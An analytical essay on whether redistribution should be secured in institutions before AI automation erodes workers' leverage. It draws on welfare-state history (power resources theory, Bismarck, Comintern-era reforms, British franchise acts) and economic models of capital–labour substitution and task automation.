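# Securing redistribution before automation weakens workers' bargaining power

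## The argument for acting early and the terms it uses

Redistribution is any arrangement that moves income or wealth from richer to poorer people, whether through taxes and transfers, public services, or rules about who owns what. Many historians and economists hold that the welfare states of the twentieth century came about because employers and governments needed ordinary workers and had reason to fear them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that, together with robots, can do nearly all the work people are now paid to do. If companies build it, employers and governments may stop needing most workers. Several writers on AI therefore conclude that people who want a share of the wealth AI produces should secure it through law, ownership or some other durable institution before their work loses its value.

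A citizen has to decide how much a politician's promise of a future basic income is worth. A union has to decide whether to bargain for higher wages this year or for a claim to profits that may arrive in a decade. A legislator can write rules now for an economy that does not yet exist, or wait until it does, when the people who would benefit from those rules may be unable to demand them.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving 50 percent of the stock of the largest American AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend, The New Republic reports. *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026), from Britain's federation of trade unions, the TUC, argues for acting quickly because business and government both want workers to adopt AI and want to head off a backlash at the polls, which gives workers a "window of leverage" in which to demand a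 better offer. *AI Is Moving Fast*, from the civic group Citizens Union, similarly argues that the public will find it far harder to obtain stakes in AI companies once those companies have captured the value. The Washington think tank Brookings (2026) described the sudden crop of proposals as a soup rather than a plan, and found that AI's effect on workers had barely figured on the American policy agenda before 2026.

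### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this.

1. **Past redistribution rested on leverage.** Leverage, or bargaining power, is the ability to impose a cost on others by withholding something they need, such as work. Owners and governments paid for pensions, schools and unemployment insurance because refusing would have cost them more. The history of the welfare state is the test here: whether reform followed the strength of organised labour, or whether other causes would have produced it anyway.
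2. **Automation will remove that leverage.** This is a forecast, and it depends on how easily AI and robots can replace people, and on whether enough work stays beyond their reach to keep human labour scarce.
3. **Those who then hold power will not keep promises that nothing backs.** Economists speak of a commitment problem when a deal that both sides would accept fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and nothing can bind that side in advance. Bargaining theory bears on this premise, and so does the record of governments that already have little need of their people's work or taxes.
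4. **Institutions built now would outlast the leverage that built them.** A legislature might entrench a rule, meaning make it harder to change than an ordinary law, or a public fund might acquire shares before they become expensive. The evidence lies in what has happened to union agreements, company pledges, public funds and constitutional guarantees after their original backers grew weak.

Therefore people should fix a share of AI's gains in institutions while they still have leverage.

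Someone who accepts every premise of the argument for acting early could still prefer to wait for better information, or to pass a law now that takes effect only when wages or employment fall below some threshold. The case for acting early therefore also requires reasons to prefer it to these alternatives.

There is also a tension in the argument, because it assumes that powerful people will break their promises to a population without leverage but obey laws made for that population's benefit. A constitution is itself a kind of promise, so anyone who holds both beliefs needs to explain why an institution would be harder to break than a promise alone. Perhaps courts and officials would have their own reasons to defend it, or perhaps citizens would already own the assets, so that taking them back would require an open seizure. Much of the disagreement among people who share the basic worry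 is about whether any such explanation works.

### Where ordinary people's leverage comes from

Workers' bargaining power comes most plainly from their work, because an employer loses money for as long as they strike. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes two American disputes in which automation was at issue. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. In 2024, dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but won protection against fully automated equipment instead.

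Workers can have leverage without striking because they can leave. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give the example of Silicon Valley firms that do their employees' laundry. The firms presumably don't expect this to multiply revenue, but it may keep a programmer from going to a competitor. Wages also pay for most of what people buy, so people's power to boycott depends partly on their having work.

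Taxes are a second source, because a government that relies on taxes from wages gains when its people are skilled, healthy and employed, and loses when they stop earning. By Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46% in Britain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, follow the political scientist Margaret Levi in stressing that states also depend on most people paying their taxes voluntarily, without constant coercion.

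Military service also gives people leverage, because a state that fights with mass armies needs recruits, and recruits can resist conscription until they get political concessions. Police and soldiers have further leverage over their own government because they can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, or they can stand aside while someone else overthrows the regime. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian governments have to find human beings to staff their security forces.

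People who have no other means of influence can still turn to riots and revolts, which threaten property and sometimes rulers' lives. Garfinkel (2021) suggests in *Is democracy a fad?* that this threat became more serious in industrial societies, because people in cities can gather quickly near the centres of power and damage to one link in a long supply chain spreads to the others.

Finally, votes let citizens withhold office from politicians who want it. Votes work differently from everything else on the list.

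### Formal and actual power

Formal power, which scholars often call *de jure* power, is power that the law grants, such as the vote. Actual power, often called *de facto* power, comes from the ability to strike, revolt, pay or coerce. A dock strike hurts the port's owners whether or not it is legal, but votes decide who governs only if officials count them, the losers leave office, and the police and army obey the winners.

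Factory workers in a nineteenth-century city who had no vote could still stop production or fill the streets, so they had actual power with very little formal power. The worry about AGI is the reverse, that every adult will keep the vote but a government could ignore an election result without losing any output, revenue or soldiers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how that might look. Elections continue and politicians nominally decide, but they turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. Protest has less effect because the state needs less public cooperation and can predict unrest. Civil liberties become easier to roll back, even without a coup.

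They use slightly different terms, separating *explicit* control, in which people deliberately steer a system by voting or choosing what to buy, from the *implicit* influence people have because economies and states cannot function without them. This is close to the distinction between formal and actual power, but the two don't match exactly. A strike counts as explicit in their scheme because people choose it deliberately, but it is a textbook case of actual power. They add that implicit influence may have mattered more than anyone noticed, since no society has ever had to manage without it.

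### Who made the argument

The idea now circulates well beyond specialists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" (quoted in Dorrell). Ramamurti, in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who found a fear across Silicon Valley that many ordinary people will "lose their economic leverage" as automation takes their jobs. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) restates the academic version of the argument, in which modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), however, disputes the mechanisms behind scenarios of gradual decline, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues. Four works set out most of the reasoning, but they disagree about what to do.

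In his February 2021 essay, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel noted that states have existed for about five thousand years and nearly all have been dictatorships, while democracy has been common for about two hundred years. To explain the change, he used a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites resist democracy less when they have less to fear from voters' policies or more to fear from revolt. Industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters because a car factory is harder to divide up than an estate, manufacturers could threaten to build elsewhere, and the schools that voters wanted also trained the manufacturers' workers. It also gave elites more to fear from revolt, because cities and mass armies made the common people more dangerous to refuse.

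Garfinkel argued that full automation would undo these changes. Strikes and draft resistance would become pointless, and machines might put down protests. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because a large class living on welfare payments would have good reason to vote for radical redistribution, and moderate redistribution would no longer benefit elites by giving them better workers. He thought a major decline in democracy was more likely than not over the coming centuries. But he was writing about forms of government rather than transfers, and he said he was unsure what anyone should do differently, so his essay supports only the premises about history and automation.

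In a December 2024 essay on capital and human ambition after AGI, Rudolf Laine developed this reasoning into a nearly complete argument for acting early. He was willing to grant that governments would introduce a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and that nobody would starve, but he asked why a state would stay generous. Since the industrial revolution, he argued, competition between states had rewarded those with educated workers and prosperous consumers. Once AI can run the economy and the army, the same competition will reward states for spending less on people and more on machines. He concluded that freedom and plenty would then depend on the benevolence of whoever is in charge, so people should secure that benevolence while they still have leverage, and in a way they have some good reason to believe will last.

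Laine worried less about poverty than about a society in which nobody could rise. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarised it, if AI does all the work, including founding companies, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, then all fortunes grow at the same rate and the ranking of rich and poor stays the same. In Laine's best case, the world resembles a much richer, more unequal and static Norway.

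Kulveit and colleagues, writing a month later, are more pessimistic about redistribution than any of the others, partly because they do not assume that a human elite ends up in control. In their scenario, firms hand decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, governments do the same, and people in general lose power without anyone having planned it. A state might respond by taxing AI companies and supporting its citizens from the proceeds. Citizens used to fund the state, which therefore had to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative. Once the state supports them instead, they lose that economic leverage and become dependent on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the burden as "shifted", meaning that society has dealt with an economy that no longer serves people by relying on a government that has less and less reason to serve them.

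They still think progressive taxes on AI revenue are worth considering. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost by following a rule, the more companies gain by evading it, and because countries that forgo some of the benefits of AI may fall behind countries that don't. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They put more hope in strengthening people's influence directly, such as through faster and more representative democratic procedures or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.

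In April 2025, Luke Drago and Laine took a position somewhere between those. They argued that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and people can affect who stays in power. In their view, AGI removes the first reason and weakens the second. They named the result after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their populations. They concluded that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", because the incentive to respect institutions would be fading while people were trying to build them.

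Their programme starts with defences against AI catastrophes, because fear of a catastrophe would give governments a reason to centralise control of the technology. Next, because they think institutions will not hold up on their own, they want to keep people economically necessary for as long as possible. They would do this by favouring AI tools that make workers more productive over systems that replace them, and by spreading ownership and control of AI widely before human labour loses its value. They admit that this is only a delay, but they want it because political change is slow and because people who have built up assets and skills of their own would enter the later period with "owned rather than borrowed power". They still support redistribution, and advise governments to prepare either a public wealth fund or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. The fund would be state-owned,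 hold stakes in highly automated companies and pay a set percentage to citizens.

Drago and Laine also refer readers to Huang and Manning's Noema essay, *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, which describes a choice between two futures. In one, people live on a basic income and hope that nobody reduces it. In the other, they receive productive capital, and the tools and skills to use it, well before advanced AI arrives. Owning an asset seems to address dependence on the state, because the owner does not have to ask for next month's payment.

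Owning capital may not be a complete safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that it does not preserve power when technology is changing fast. The English landed aristocracy, for example, entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

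## Did organised labour win the welfare state?

The argument for acting early starts from the claim that employers and governments paid for redistribution because ordinary people could make them regret refusing. This could mean that workers' leverage was sufficient, so that they got a welfare state wherever they organised well enough. It could also mean that leverage was necessary and no government would have acted without it, which is the reading that makes automation most alarming. Or leverage may have been one of several causes, in which case losing it would leave redistribution smaller and less secure but wouldn't end it.

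### Power resources theory

Power resources theory, which the sociologists Walter Korpi, John Stephens and Gøsta Esping-Andersen developed in the 1970s and 1980s, holds that workers won the welfare state for themselves. It starts from the difference between owners of capital and workers. A few people own most of the capital and can accumulate more. Workers can't store their labour, they stand to lose more from unemployment or illness than owners do, and a worker acting alone has little power over an employer. Korpi and Stephens thought that if workers stayed unorganised, owners would control the state almost completely, even in a democracy.

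Democracies let people form associations, and there are many workers. When workers join unions, employers have to bargain with all of them at once, which narrows the gaps in pay before tax. If workers also form a party that wins office, it can tax the rich more heavily and spend the money on everyone else. Unions have sometimes negotiated directly with governments too, accepting smaller wage rises in return for generous social policy.

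Neither Korpi nor Stephens claimed that left parties did all of this alone. Catholic parties also built large welfare states, though Stephens argued that theirs taxed less progressively and shared benefits less equally. Esping-Andersen later sorted rich countries into three "worlds" of welfare: social democratic, Christian democratic and liberal. Huber and Stephens argue that a country's type depended on which parties governed it over the long run.

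### What the cross-country data show

The most careful test of the theory on incomes is *Distribution and Redistribution in Postindustrial Democracies*, by Bradley, Huber and colleagues (2003). One of those colleagues, Stephens, was testing his own theory. They used 61 household surveys from fourteen rich democracies, taken between 1967 and 1997. For each survey they calculated the Gini coefficient on market incomes and again after taxes and cash benefits. The Gini measures inequality on a scale from 0, when every household has the same income, to 100, when one household has everything. They kept only households headed by someone aged 25 to 59. Many people who expect a good state pension save little else for retirement, so including pensioners would exaggerate how many people the state rescues from poverty.

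Here are the averages for six of the countries. Years in a coalition count in proportion to the left's share of the governing parties' seats.

| Country | Gini before taxes and benefits | Gini after | Reduction | Workers in unions | Years of left government since 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 32.7 | 20.2 | 37.9% | 80% | 32 |
| Norway | 29.8 | 21.5 | 27.5% | 55% | 32 |
| Netherlands | 37.5 | 26.0 | 30.6% | 26% | 10 |
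| Australia | 37.5 | 28.5 | 24.0% | 40% | 12 |
| Germany | 32.2 | 26.2 | 18.7% | 32% | 11 |
| United States | 39.8 | 32.8 | 17.6% | 17% | 0 |

Sweden and the United States fit the theory, but the countries in the middle of the table fit it less well. For example, the Netherlands had half as much union membership as Norway and a third as much left government, yet it reduced inequality by more.

Across all 61 surveys, unions mattered most for the distribution of market income. A union membership rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with a pre-tax Gini about 1.1 points lower, after allowing for unemployment and single-mother families. In standardised terms, a country one standard deviation higher in union membership was half a standard deviation lower in inequality (-0.50). The strongest political influence on redistribution by the state was how long the left had governed, with a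 total standardised effect of 0.75. Slightly more than half of that effect came from larger taxes and transfers, and the rest from who paid and who received. Christian democratic government had roughly no net effect, because those parties spent heavily but gave less of the money to people with the lowest incomes.

The 0.75 figure needs a large caveat because union membership and left government were so closely correlated (0.80) that Bradley and colleagues could not put both into the same equation. When they swapped one for the other, the equation fit about as well. They credited left government because parliaments made the major decisions on welfare programmes, and because strong labour movements, such as Australia's, failed to build generous welfare states when left parties were out of office. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on historical case studies, and the regression can't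 confirm it.

Bradley and colleagues' data also suggest that poor majorities don't vote themselves transfers unless somebody organises them. The economists Thomas Romer, Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard had reasoned that the typical voter earns less than the average income, and therefore gains when the state taxes everyone at one rate and shares out the proceeds equally. The further the typical voter's income falls below the average, the more redistribution that voter should want. But countries with wider wage gaps redistributed less, and even that relationship vanished once Bradley and colleagues allowed for politics and the size of the welfare state.

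All of this evidence concerns how generous established welfare states were. It does not show why governments started them, and it leaves out free public services and most pensions. All fourteen economies needed their workers, so the data include no case in which labour had lost all its leverage.

### Bismarck's insurance laws

Germany is the standard counterexample. It introduced compulsory insurance against sickness in 1883, against accidents in 1884, and for old age and disability in 1889, decades before any socialist held national office there. Otto von Bismarck, the conservative chancellor, pushed these laws through while another law, in force from 1878 to 1890, banned socialist organisations and their meetings. Men over 25 could vote, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. A state with little reason to listen to its workers appears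 to have given them a welfare system for its own purposes.

However, those purposes were closely tied to workers. Acemoglu and Robinson point out in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that Germany had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. They quote a historian's judgement that Bismarck's main aim was "to avoid revolution through timely social reform" and to reconcile workers to the state. German socialists didn't write or pass the laws, and the police were harassing them at the time, but without them Bismarck would have had much less reason to act. So labour could get results without being in government or even operating legally, but the case is no evidence that rulers give benefits to people they have no reason to fear.

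Acemoglu and Robinson also note that workers got the vote in Britain and France, where unions were weak, while Germany's much stronger labour movement got insurance. They explain the difference by arguing that a movement able to make frequent threats has more reason to believe promises of future benefits.

### Employers who wanted social insurance

Some scholars think power resources theory is wrong about the role of employers. Peter Swenson, who studied the United States and Sweden, argued that employers could gain from social insurance because firms that already paid for their workers' sickness or old age would no longer lose out to rivals that paid for nothing. Isabela Mares stressed differences between firms. In industries exposed to foreign competition, jobs are risky, and employers may prefer that the state insure their workers if raising wages to compensate for the risk would lose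 them sales.

In the most common version, someone who spends years learning to run a machine used in only one industry takes a risk, because the skill is worth little if that industry shrinks. Unemployment insurance makes workers more willing to take that risk, so employers get the specialists they need. If this is right, countries that train more people for particular trades should redistribute more. Bradley and colleagues included vocational training in their analysis and found no significant effect on redistribution, although they had training data for only 49 of the 61 surveys and filled in the others with national averages.

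Korpi (2006) replied that employers had often opposed the growth of welfare states, sometimes consented to it, and very rarely led it. Leading is hard to distinguish from consenting in the records, because an employer who backs a bill to prevent a worse one looks much like an employer who wanted the bill all along. Some employers in some industries probably did want such bills.

But even if Mares and Swenson are entirely right, this is not much comfort to someone worried about automation. The employers in these accounts supported insurance without a strike because they needed to attract workers, keep them and persuade them to learn a trade.

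### Mass war

Armies also needed people, and in nineteenth-century Austria military leaders' worries about unfit recruits helped to inspire early labour protection and social insurance. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that mass conscription later changed ideas of fair taxation: if the state sent poor men to fight, the rich, who often profited from the war, should pay more. Obinger and his co-authors emphasise need. Every country that fought had to provide income for disabled veterans and soldiers' dependants, and the destruction and economic crises that followed created huge demand for protection. Germany after 1918 had to care for 1.5 million disabled ex-servicemen, half a million war widows and nearly two million orphans, and it spent as much as a fifth of its budget on veterans and dependants.

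The wars were an important part of the history of twentieth-century welfare, but mobilisation was not the only cause of reform around 1919. Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the First World War, yet all adopted a working week of 48 hours or less in 1919. Britain and the United States fought in the war and passed no such national law.

### Fear of revolution

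Rulers' fear of revolution is hard to measure by counting riots at home, because a bad harvest might cause both the riots and the reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, therefore looked at revolutions in neighbouring countries. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king already knew about the fighting in Vienna and Berlin when crowds gathered outside the palace in Copenhagen, and he offered them a liberal constitution. Danish hardship did not cause the fighting in Vienna, so revolutions abroad are a better measure of the perceived threat than unrest at home, although a Europe-wide slump could still have caused unrest everywhere at once.

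Aidt and Jensen studied European countries from 1820 to 1938. As Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75 percent higher odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries, and the link was stronger between countries that were close in language or distance. A country with a 9 percent chance of reform would have about a 15 percent chance after such a revolution. The effect is substantial, but most revolutions abroad would still not have been followed by reform at home, and the study measures the right to vote rather than benefits. Aidt and colleagues also quote the economist Roger Congleton, who objects that governments nearly always made these reforms through the existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect.

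The main evidence on benefits and working hours comes from Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Reforming to Survive* (2022). They argue that the Bolshevik revolution of 1917 frightened elites in countries that stayed capitalist, and that those elites made concessions to workers because revolution seemed worse. They measure this fear using the invitations that the Bolsheviks sent to foreign groups in January 1919 to found the Communist International, or Comintern, in Moscow. The Bolsheviks invited only radicals, not moderate socialists, so an invitation was in effect an expert opinion on where workers might revolt, and the government there could take it as a warning.

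Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* compare changes in countries with and without an invited group, allowing for income and population. The main sample has 105 countries and runs to 1925. Countries with an invited group went on to set legal working weeks about 8 to 10 hours shorter in most versions of the analysis, and about 6.6 hours shorter when the analysis also allowed for what other countries in the region were doing. In 1925, countries with an invited group paid sickness benefit for 16 to 28 weeks longer and unemployment benefit for 6 to 8 weeks longer.

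The average drop of ten hours is less dramatic than it looks. Rasmussen and Knutsen had to assign a number to countries with no law on men's hours, and they chose 72. A country that passed its first 48-hour law therefore falls by 24 hours in the data, however long people had actually been working. The average would drop by ten hours if about four in ten invited countries passed such a law and the rest did nothing.

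The results for social insurance are also less steady than the results for hours. When the comparison starts in 1900, invited countries covered industrial workers better against all five risks: unemployment, old age, sickness, maternity and accidents. When it starts in 1914, only the differences for unemployment and accidents remain statistically significant. When Rasmussen and Knutsen used attendance at the first Comintern congress instead of invitations and controlled for union membership, the estimated effect on hours fell to 3.4 and was no longer significant. That version had only 25 countries, and union membership had no clear effect in it either, so it can't really be used to separate the effect of fear of revolution from that of ordinary union strength, which went together.

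Norway is more informative about motives. Its parliament voted down an eight-hour day in 1909 and 1915, then passed one in 1919, the same year that radicals took the Labour Party into the Comintern. In *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, Rasmussen and Knutsen quote the head of the employers' federation, who said it used to fight such demands "with all the means at our disposal" but would now have to give up some old principles. They also quote a leading Conservative, who said the choice was between electoral reform and civil war. If employers had wanted these laws for the sake of skills or trade, they should have split by industry, with some in favour long before 1917. Instead, business leaders and politicians changed their minds at the same time. Rasmussen and Knutsen chose Norway partly because they could read the archives and partly because fear of revolution was high there, so the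 case shows that this fear could lead to reform but not how often it did.

The fear had faded by 1923 or 1924. Rasmussen and Knutsen found that the measures already in force by then lasted, while those that politicians had promised but not yet passed never took effect.

Frightened elites did not always make concessions. American radicals received invitations to Moscow too, but the main US government responses in the appendices' list of reforms are a 1918 act against anarchist immigrants and a 1921 cap on immigration from Europe. Elites sometimes did redistribute out of fear, even without unions or elections playing a part. Acemoglu and Robinson point to South Korea and Taiwan, whose rulers worried about communism spreading from China. South Korea's 1949 land reform redistributed half of the country's farmland.

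### Britain from 1832 to 1945

Britain had almost every one of these forces at some point, and it has better records than most countries.

The Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of disorder, from the machine-breaking Luddites to the Swing riots of 1830, in which farm labourers rose across the countryside. The prime minister, Earl Grey, opposed universal suffrage and told parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The act raised the electorate to 813,000 but left some 23 million people without a vote.

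Aidt and colleagues compared constituencies by how much rioting took place nearby, using the road network along which the Swing riots spread to separate the riots' effect from other local causes. They conclude that without the riots, the parties favouring reform would have had no majority in the Commons elected in 1831. But an early study by Aidt and Franck found that meetings, petitions and peaceful demonstrations moved members' votes on the bill itself, while violence did not. It seems that frightened voters chose a reforming parliament, and orderly pressure then got the bill through it.

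In 1867 a second act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million and gave working men a majority in the towns. It followed an economic slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt the well-known alternative explanation that Benjamin Disraeli, who led the Conservatives in the Commons, was seeking votes. They point out that the act enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the boroughs but only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and that the party lost the next election. A third act, in 1884, doubled the electorate again. By their account, the pressure for reform came from crowds and reform leagues, and trade unions were of little importance in Britain during this period.

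The state then grew. An act of 1870 committed the government to universal schooling, and the proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent that year to 100 percent in 1900. Between 1906 and 1914 a Liberal government introduced state pensions, health and unemployment insurance and minimum wages. The government collected 8.12 percent of national product in tax in 1867, and by 1927 it was collecting 18.8 percent. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales, on the same scale as before, rose from 40.0 in 1823 to 62.7 in 1871, then fell to 55 in 1881 and 44.3 in 1901.

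Acemoglu and Robinson interpret this as votes producing redistribution, and the order of events fits. Zissimos, in *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, challenges their theory with the finding that European states typically had no redistributive income taxes before they widened the franchise. If that's so, the elite could not easily have bought workers off with transfers while keeping the vote to itself. But the finding, like the British dates, also fits the view that votes mattered.

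The inequality figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that nineteenth-century income data are not very reliable, and at least one economic historian disputes the pattern. Nearly all of the measured fall had also happened by 1901, before the Liberals passed any of their insurance laws, so pensions and benefits can't explain it. Acemoglu and Robinson give a growing supply of skilled workers as one of the main causes. Schooling may have helped, but voting reduces inequality more slowly and less directly through schooling than through taxing the rich and paying the poor. The tax figures span the First World War, which raised taxes everywhere it was fought.

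By 1945 organised labour was no longer weak. The Labour Party, which trade unions had helped to found in 1900, won a large majority that July, and in 1946 it passed laws creating comprehensive national insurance and the National Health Service. No episode in British history fits power resources theory better. Yet the plan for national insurance came from William Beveridge, a Liberal, in a report commissioned by the wartime coalition, and parliament passed family allowances shortly before Labour took office. The country had also just spent six years asking its whole population to work and fight. There was some fear of revolution too. In 1943 the Conservative MP Quintin Hogg told the Commons that if people did not get social reform, they would turn to social revolution. Labour's majority probably made the settlement larger and faster than it would have been under a Conservative government,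 but its effect is hard to separate from that of the war.

### Strikes, votes and fear

Workers' leverage was clearly not enough on its own to win the welfare state. Australia's unions were strong but needed a party in office to get much from the state. American leaders who feared revolution kept foreigners out instead of shortening the working week.

Organised labour was not strictly necessary either. British workers won the vote when unions were weak, and South Korean farmers got land without a union. The Netherlands redistributed a great deal with a quarter of its workers in unions and Christian democrats usually in power. The evidence best fits the view that organised labour was one important cause among several.

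This offers little reassurance, because most of the other causes also depended on someone needing ordinary people. Employers who wanted social insurance needed skilled workers, and generals needed fit recruits. Bismarck and the Norwegian Conservatives feared a working class that could stop production or fill the streets. If leverage means any ability to damage the interests of the powerful, then something like it was present in every large case here. The clearest exception is votes for women, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute mostly to changing social values, though they add that it had no major consequences for redistribution from rich to poor. The rivals to power resources theory therefore weaken the claim that unions built the welfare state, but they do little to weaken the broader premise that redistribution depends on leverage. AI could weaken several of these other causes at the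 same time.

It matters which kind of leverage won workers their gains, because AI would not affect every kind in the same way. Strikes and the threat of them seem to have done most for wages, but they stop working once an employer can manage without the strikers. Fear of revolt explains the timing of reforms better than anything else, especially in 1832 and 1919. That fear depends on whether a crowd could win, and so on who or what the government can send against it. Votes seem to have decided how much the state redistributed once it had begun, and AI does not take away anyone's vote.

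The best argument against acting early is therefore that redistribution depends mainly on votes. If left parties could have done as much without strong unions, a good deal of redistribution might survive automation. This is hard to know because the countries with long spells of left government were largely the ones with strong unions (the correlation is 0.80). The United States is the nearest thing to a test. It had 17 percent of workers in unions and no left government, yet taxes and benefits reduced inequality among working-age households by 17.6 percent, almost as much as in Germany, although American employers still needed those workers.

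## Will automation remove workers' leverage?

Every government and employer in the history of the welfare state has needed people to work. People who forecast that AI will end this need claim both that machines will be able to do the work and that the machines' owners will lose little when people refuse to do it. Much of the disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily capital (machines, buildings, software and now AI) replaces people in production. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital and employers respond by using 2 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only half a percent more, it is 0.5.

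### A worked example

Economists often describe an economy with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

$$Y = \left[aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

*Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and σ is the elasticity. The weight *a*, here 0.35, sets how much capital counts. If employers pay for each input what its last unit adds to output, the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, is (1−*a*)*L*^ρ divided by the expression in the square brackets. With one unit of capital and one of labour, the labour share is 65 percent whatever the elasticity.

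If each worker has ten times as much capital, the effect on the labour share depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, so capital's term in the brackets shrinks from 0.35 to 0.035 and the labour share rises to 0.65/0.685, or about 95 percent. There are too few people to run all the machines, so owners bid up wages. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so capital's term grows to about 1.11 and the labour share falls to 0.65/1.76, or about 37 percent. Wages rise by 113 percent in the first case and 76 percent in the second, so workers' pay can rise even when their share falls.

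But leverage depends on what owners lose when workers stop working. A rough measure is how much output falls when labour is set to zero in the same production function.

| Capital per worker | Labour share, elasticity 0.5 | Output lost in a total strike | Labour share, elasticity 2 | Output lost in a total strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 37% | 60% |
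| 100 | 99% | 100% | 16% | 29% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a strike by all workers stops production, however many machines there are. At 2, the strike does less damage as capital accumulates, but the share of output lost is always larger than labour's share of income. This is because a wage reflects what an employer would lose if one more worker left and the remaining staff could still cover the most valuable work, whereas nobody can cover it if everyone leaves. Workers whose share has fallen to 16 percent can therefore still withhold 29 percent of output. Since the economy has grown seventeenfold by then, that 29 percent is about five times its initial output.

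So workers can keep their leverage even as the labour share falls, at least if they act together. The two figures converge only as the elasticity approaches infinity, when workers and machines are interchangeable.

Nobody has organised a strike by every worker, as the example assumes, and strikers run out of savings. But an employer can't build an automated port in the middle of a dispute, so the elasticity is probably lower over a few weeks than over a decade, and a sudden strike may hurt more than the table suggests. An elasticity of 2 is also implausible for today's economy, because it would mean that ordinary machinery could produce 12 percent of normal output with nobody at work.

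### Why AI might be different from earlier machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accept that capital and labour have needed each other until now. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, a 1 percent improvement in the robots would be worth ten times as much as the same improvement in the workers, so inventors would concentrate on the robots.

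A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, which is why accumulating capital has tended to raise wages and lower the return on each machine. Trammell and Patel think advanced AI and robotics will reverse this. A robot that can do everything a person can do doesn't need a worker to operate it, so owners could keep adding machines without running short of people, and nearly all income would eventually go to capital.

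The essay uses "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still have jobs, perhaps very well-paid ones. The essay does not forecast when this will happen. It mentions a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median date for machines able to automate all human work was just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058, but AI has advanced a great deal since then.

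Trammell and Patel also doubt that governments could keep labour necessary permanently by steering technology. If a machine that replaces a worker can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to build. This counts against steering technology as a permanent plan, though Drago and Laine only wanted it as a delay. It also means that when unions use their leverage to win higher pay, they make it more profitable to replace their members.

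Trammell and Patel do not conclude that democracy must fail. They suggest that people might keep real power through their ability to destroy things, even if they are no longer needed for production, and they mention the worry that AI will let more people make biological weapons. In a comment on the essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that such weapons mostly threaten people, and threaten a state less the more it runs on machines. A government would also have strong reason to shrink or control a population that could blackmail it. The reply seems right, because fear of an attack gives a government a reason to disarm people, whereas needing skilled workers gives it a reason to educate them.

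### Wages could collapse while work still matters

In the worked example, capital grew while the technology stayed the same, but Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let the technology change. They divide work into very small tasks, ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. A machine is a perfect substitute for a person in those tasks. But the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so a shortage of one task limits how much the others can add to output.

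Wages then depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. Investment raises wages because each person works alongside more machines. Automation can also raise them at first by making the economy more productive, but it crowds workers into fewer tasks that only humans can do. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, some people end up doing work that machines can do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. With the simulations' starting values and no further investment, this would happen once machines could do about 82 percent of tasks, and pay would then be a little over a third of its starting level.

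Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

- If machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output rise indefinitely, with output growing at roughly 2 percent a year.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. The economy ends up growing at 18 percent a year.
- If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
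- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse but begin to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

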